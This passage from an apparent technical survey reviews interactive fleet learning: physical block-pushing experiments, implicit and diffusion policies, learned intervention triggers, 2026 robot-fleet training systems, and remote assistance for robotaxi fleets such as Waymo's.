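The physical experiment used the four arms of two ABB YuMi robots in labs half a mile apart. Each arm had a square wooden workspace in which it pushed a small blue cube to a randomly chosen goal. At every step it received an overhead image, with the goal drawn in by software, and pushed the cube a fixed distance from one of its four sides. A fault occurred when the cube hit the boundary or moved into either of two corners that the arm couldn't reach.

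Two of the paper's authors supervised the four arms. They teleoperated an arm over the internet by choosing one of the four pushes on a keyboard, and they reset it by moving the cube by hand. The starting policy came from 375 human examples, which Hoque and colleagues expanded to 3,750 by altering the images' contrast, brightness and sharpness. They compared C.U.R. with Constraint, Random and Fleet-EnsembleDAgger, running three trials of each. Each trial had 250 steps on four arms, for a total of 12,000 pushes.

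C.U.R. again had the most successes, the highest ROHE, the fewest hard resets and the least idle time, but its lead was small. In the earlier version of the paper, which had a single run per algorithm, ROHE did not improve over time. Hoque and colleagues suggested that 250 steps were too few to improve a policy that was already fairly good. In the published version, they give two other reasons for the modest results. One is that risk is harder to estimate from camera images than from the compact state descriptions available in simulation. The other is that uncertainty is a less useful signal when the supervisors are human.

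The measure of uncertainty in this experiment was the entropy of the network's output:

H = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability the network assigns to action a. With four possible pushes, H ranges from zero, when one push has probability 1, to two bits, when all four are equally likely.

Suppose the goal lies diagonally from the cube, so pushing right first and pushing up first are equally good. If a supervisor program always pushes right, the network learns to give that push a probability near 1, and the entropy falls towards zero. But people may push right half the time and up the other half. A network that has learned their behaviour perfectly gives each push a probability of 0.5, for an entropy of one bit, which more examples won't reduce. The robot may then keep calling for help when either push would be fine, taking up a person's time unnecessarily. *IIFL* later addressed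 this with a policy that can represent several good actions.

The ratio of people to robots may also have kept the differences small. With two people for four arms, half the fleet could receive help at any moment, compared with a tenth in simulation, so the order in which robots got help mattered less. The experiment shows that the whole loop can run on real hardware with remote people, but it is a weak test of the rules because the task was simple, the trials were short and the supervisors knew the system they were evaluating.

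### Rebuilding the connection

Communication between the arms and the central computer took 0.86 seconds per step in the original system, which used standard tools for remote login and file transfer. At every step, the system wrote image files to all the machines. One machine held the login details for all the others, which was a security risk, and the university's firewall confined the system to the campus.

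The Berkeley group later replaced this system with software described in *FogROS2-SGC* (Chen, Hoque and colleagues, 2023). The software extends ROS2, a widely used set of tools for connecting the parts of a robot system. It gives each stream of data, such as the images from one camera, a permanent identifier that does not depend on where the robot is. Routers use these identifiers to pass encrypted messages between separate networks, so a lab can share a camera's images without opening the rest of its network.

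On the same block-pushing setup, the new software cut communication time by 64%, to 0.31 seconds per step. This saves just over two minutes in a 250-step trial. Communication time includes sending the images and waiting for all four arms to synchronize, but not the network's calculations or the arms' movements. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of allocation rules on the faster system.

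They also moved the central computer to Pittsburgh, 3,600 km from the robots, which firewall restrictions had made impossible with the original system. Communication then took 0.58 seconds per step, still a third less than the original system had needed within Berkeley.

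## Later supervisors, signals and working fleets, 2023 to 2026

Another difficulty in the block-pushing experiment was that people do the same task in different ways, which a faster connection did not address. Gaurav Datta, Hoque and colleagues worked on this problem in their 2023 paper *IIFL* (Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning). They allowed each supervisor to follow their own near-optimal policy, rather than assuming that all supervisors act alike.

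### Supervisors who disagree

An ordinary policy network is explicit, meaning that it takes in a state and outputs an action, which is why it averages the examples of people who pass an obstacle on different sides. An implicit policy takes in a state s together with a candidate action a, and outputs a single number, the energy E(s, a). The energy is low for actions that people would take in that state. To act, the robot searches for an action with low energy. Left and right can both have low energy while straight ahead has high energy, so the policy can represent both routes. The energies also define a probability for each action:

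π(a | s) = exp(−E(s, a)) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the total over all possible actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. With continuous actions, calculating it takes too much computation.

The usual test for uncertainty, disagreement among several networks, breaks down here. All the networks may have learned that both routes are fine, but if one picks left and another picks right, the system mistakes this for doubt. Datta and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of actions. They train two energy models on different samples of the data and measure the Jeffreys divergence between them. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, calculated in both directions and added up. For energy models it simplifies to:

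D_J = avg over a∼π₁ of [E₂(s, a) − E₁(s, a)] + avg over a∼π₂ of [E₁(s, a) − E₂(s, a)]

Each average is over actions drawn from one of the two models. Z(s) cancels out, so the system can estimate the divergence from samples.

For example, a robot might push a block in one of four directions. If both models assign an energy of 0 to "right" and "up" and 5 to the other two pushes, the divergence is zero and the robot carries on, even though the entropy is about one bit. If one model assigns 0 only to "right" and the other only to "up", with 5 for every other push, the divergence is about 9.7. In this second case the models have learned different things, which suggests that the state is unlike the training data.

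IIFL ranks robots in the same order as Fleet-EnsembleDAgger, the explicit method that Datta and colleagues chose as their baseline. They did not compare IIFL with C.U.R.

In a simulated cube-stacking task, ten supervisor programs formed four groups, and each group had its own way of gripping the cube. The fleet completed an average of 26.7 tasks with IIFL and 7.0 with the explicit baseline. The policy was frozen during these runs, so they tested the kind of policy and how help was allocated, but not learning from interventions. The physical test again used four robot arms and two people, with an obstacle in the middle of each workspace. When both routes around the obstacle were equally long, one person pushed the block clockwise and the other anticlockwise. ROHE was 0.71 with IIFL and 0.13 with the baseline.

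The abstract describes these gains as a 2.8 times higher success rate and a 4.5 times higher ROHE. Both figures appear to count only the increase over the baseline. As plain ratios, the results are about 3.8 and 5.5 times the baseline.

Much of IIFL's gain in the physical experiments came from the change of policy rather than from human teaching. The explicit policy had 7.0 successes even with interactive teaching. An implicit policy trained only on recordings, with people on hand just for resets, had 20.3. IIFL, which combines an implicit policy with interactive teaching, had 36.3.

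Implicit policies took 18 times as much computing time to train as explicit networks and 82 times as much to choose an action, which added about half a second per decision. Estimating uncertainty took 340 times as long, though still less than a second for 100 robots. A real walking robot can't pause for these calculations the way a simulator can.

Hoque's dissertation points to a newer kind of policy that can also represent several good actions. A diffusion policy produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so different starting points can lead to different actions. *Diffusion Policy for Interactive Fleet Learning with Scalable Human Supervision* (Shen, 2026) applies one to the IFL Benchmark's AllegroHand task. The robots request help when the diffusion loss, the network's error in predicting the noise, exceeds a threshold. The diffusion policy succeeded more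 often than the simpler network it replaced. Recalibrating the threshold from the outcomes of attempts also helped keep requests within a limited budget of human help. AllegroHand is a good test because C.U.R. had made the least progress there, but it is the only task Shen evaluates.

### When uncertainty is the wrong signal

A network can be wrong without being uncertain. Hoque concedes that "models are generally ignorant of their own blind spots" and suggests looking for uncertainty estimates with statistical guarantees.

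*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes two failures of uncertainty as a signal for requesting help, both in a driving simulator. In one, the car ahead suddenly turns right and the human expert thinks an intervention is necessary, but the learner does not ask for help because the disagreement among the networks stays below the threshold. In the other, a more experienced learner comes to a curve it can handle, but the uncertainty signal triggers a request for help anyway.

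These cases show that both errors happen, but not how often. They also test EnsembleDAgger's signal, which contains no estimate of risk. C.U.R. includes such an estimate and might have flagged the turning car if its training examples had included similar failures.

The alternative that Cai and colleagues propose, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), learns when a person would step in:

1. A person watches the learner for several runs and takes over when necessary.
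2. AIM trains a network to score actions. In the states where the person acted, the person's action gets a target of −1. The learner's own action gets +1 if it differs from the person's by more than a set amount.
3. A further training rule passes scores back from each state to the one before it, so the score can rise ahead of a likely mistake.
4. The learner then works without constant supervision. It asks for help when the score of its intended action exceeds a threshold, and takes back control once its actions are close to the person's.
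5. Training continues. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions get +1, and it asks less often.

ThriftyDAgger has a fixed budget for requests, but with AIM the number of requests falls by itself. Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in both the burden of human takeovers and learning efficiency.

AIM's experiments used a single agent, not a fleet. Its score could serve as a Fleet-DAgger priority function, since it gives one number per robot, but several supervisors would cause a problem because AIM scores the learner's action by its distance from what one person did. If the person pushed a block right and the robot pushes it up, the robot's action gets +1 even when both pushes are equally good. AIM could therefore bring back the needless calls that IIFL was meant to prevent. It also learns directly only from states where a person has acted, so its scores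 may be unreliable in other states.

### Three fleets of physical robots

By 2026, research groups were training fleets of physical robots that run vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. These models can attempt many tasks but are often unreliable at any particular one, and further training on the fleet's experience is meant to make them more reliable. Three of these projects differ in who decides when a person steps in.

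In *SOP* (2026), from the robot company AgiBot, people decide when to intervene. The system can use different training methods, and the one based on human corrections, HG-DAgger, is human-gated. The argument for this choice is that corrections are most useful when they address the current policy's mistakes. If robots collect data for days before the next update, many corrections address the mistakes of an outdated policy.

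SOP therefore keeps the delay short. Each robot uploads its data after every attempt, and a central learner trains on a mixture of new and old data. New data makes up 20% to 80% of the mixture for each task, with a larger share when the model's recent errors on that task are high. The robots receive the updated policy within seconds or tens of seconds and switch to it between attempts.

The robots folded cloth, assembled boxes and restocked groceries. Training took hours rather than days, and the time needed to reach a given level of performance fell almost in proportion to the number of robots. Faster training doesn't necessarily reduce human labour, because if every robot needs a watcher, four robots training for one hour require four hours of watching, the same as one robot training for four hours.

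*SOP* names Fleet-DAgger as the closest earlier work but describes it as "simulation-only", although Hoque and colleagues also tested it on four physical arms in their 2022 paper. *SOP* correctly states that the 2022 system learned one task at a time and was not designed for large pretrained models.

In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people with different jobs supervise twelve robots. A Floor Operator walks among the robots, decides when one needs a takeover and resets the scenes by hand. A Teleoperator stays at a remote-control station and only takes over robots and demonstrates recoveries. A trained model also predicts from each robot's state whether it needs a takeover, so either the Floor Operator or the software can trigger one.

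The argument for separate roles in HELP is partly that skilled teleoperators take a long time to train, so having them walk around and reset scenes wastes their time. The Floor Operator needs less training and, by watching many robots at once, learns which failures recur. They can then set up scenes where the policy usually fails, so the Teleoperator spends time on the most useful corrections. In the 2022 model, the same people did both jobs. HELP is limited by having a single Teleoperator, who can give each of twelve robots at most five minutes of help per hour on average.

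HELP also learns from what the robots do on their own. A separate model segments each recording into stretches of progress, idling, failure and recovery, and the policy trains on the useful parts. On four tasks, HELP reached success rates of 80% to 95% and raised the rate of task completion to between 1.7 and 4.2 times its starting level. With the same amount of human correction, success rates rose 1.5 to 3 times as much when the policy also trained on the segmented recordings. This is evidence for the segmentation method, but it doesn't show that separate roles work better than two people sharing both jobs.

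*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes Collective Experience Learning, in which people correct the robots only during an initial phase of human demonstrations and HG-DAgger. After that, people only mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. The argument is that a fleet can grow faster than a company can hire and train teleoperators, so the robots should learn by copying actions from the fleet's own work.

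The method uses failures to choose which successes to study:

1. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of it, ending about a third of a second before the recorded end.
2. It compares the camera images and joint positions in this clip with those in the fleet's successful attempts, allowing for differences in speed.
3. It picks the closest matches, typically ten, and adds a second of recording on either side.
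4. The policy trains on these segments more often than on the rest of the successful data. It never copies actions from failed attempts.

A robot that fumbles while putting a phone into its box can thus learn from another robot that got past the same point. Under the 2022 algorithms, a team that did only resets could never improve the policy, but here much the same human work is enough for learning to continue.

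With 96 robots, the success rate in a phone-packaging task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 95 to 118 of 120 trials. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials, on robots that had not supplied training data. A robot or program developed a fault every 22 minutes on average during the 96-robot run, but faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time.

People still have to do some work after every attempt, so a larger fleet needs more human labour, though the work requires less skill. The method also needs successes to copy, so it has nothing to retrieve for a mistake that no robot has recovered from. This is one reason to start with human corrections.

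None of the three projects compares its system directly with C.U.R. They also use different robots and tasks, so their success rates can't show who should decide when people step in.

### Remote help on the road

Driverless vehicles make up the largest fleets for which companies have published details of remote help. In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles, compared with one supervisor for every ten robots in the 2022 simulations. The agents work from a shared pool instead of watching particular cars. When a car's driving system is uncertain, it sends a request, and software matches the request with a free agent, who usually gives advice within seconds and returns to the pool.

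Other companies described similar arrangements in letters to Senator Markey. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's driverless trucks send requests for advice and, if nobody answers, make a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the motorway. According to Tesla's letter, software assigns queued help requests to operators, who can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

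The letters contain less about learning. Motional's letter comes closest to interactive fleet learning, as it states that driving plans reviewed by a person can become training data for the whole fleet. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. The company credits better lane changing and avoidance for the drop, but these shares do not show how much the total number of requests fell.

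All seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Outsiders therefore can't calculate anything like ROHE for these fleets. The same office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Such mistakes matter more in a fleet that learns from its supervisors, because a wrong answer in the training data could affect every vehicle.

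Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests during San Francisco's power cut, which Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) dates to 20 December. The surge is hard to explain by coincidence. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars and 70 agents, and each car needs a person 1.5% of the time. If the needs are independent, 45 cars need help at once on average, and more than 70 do only about 0.02% of the time. But if one event raises the rate to 5% across the fleet, an average of 150 cars need help at once, more than twice the number of agents.

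Waymo had introduced its confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it began giving the cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In effect, this raises the threshold for requesting confirmation across the whole fleet at once.

Companies can also reduce the number of vehicles that may need help, whereas the 2022 model keeps the fleet's size fixed. Waymo paused its service during the power cut and again in November 2026, when several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Zoox's letter describes a more gradual approach, in which the company monitors how busy its remote staff are and can call in more people, move work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available.

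During the power cut, some robotaxis also blocked others. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Fleet-DAgger's priority functions have the same limitation. They may give a low score to a car with a minor problem even when ten others are stuck behind it.
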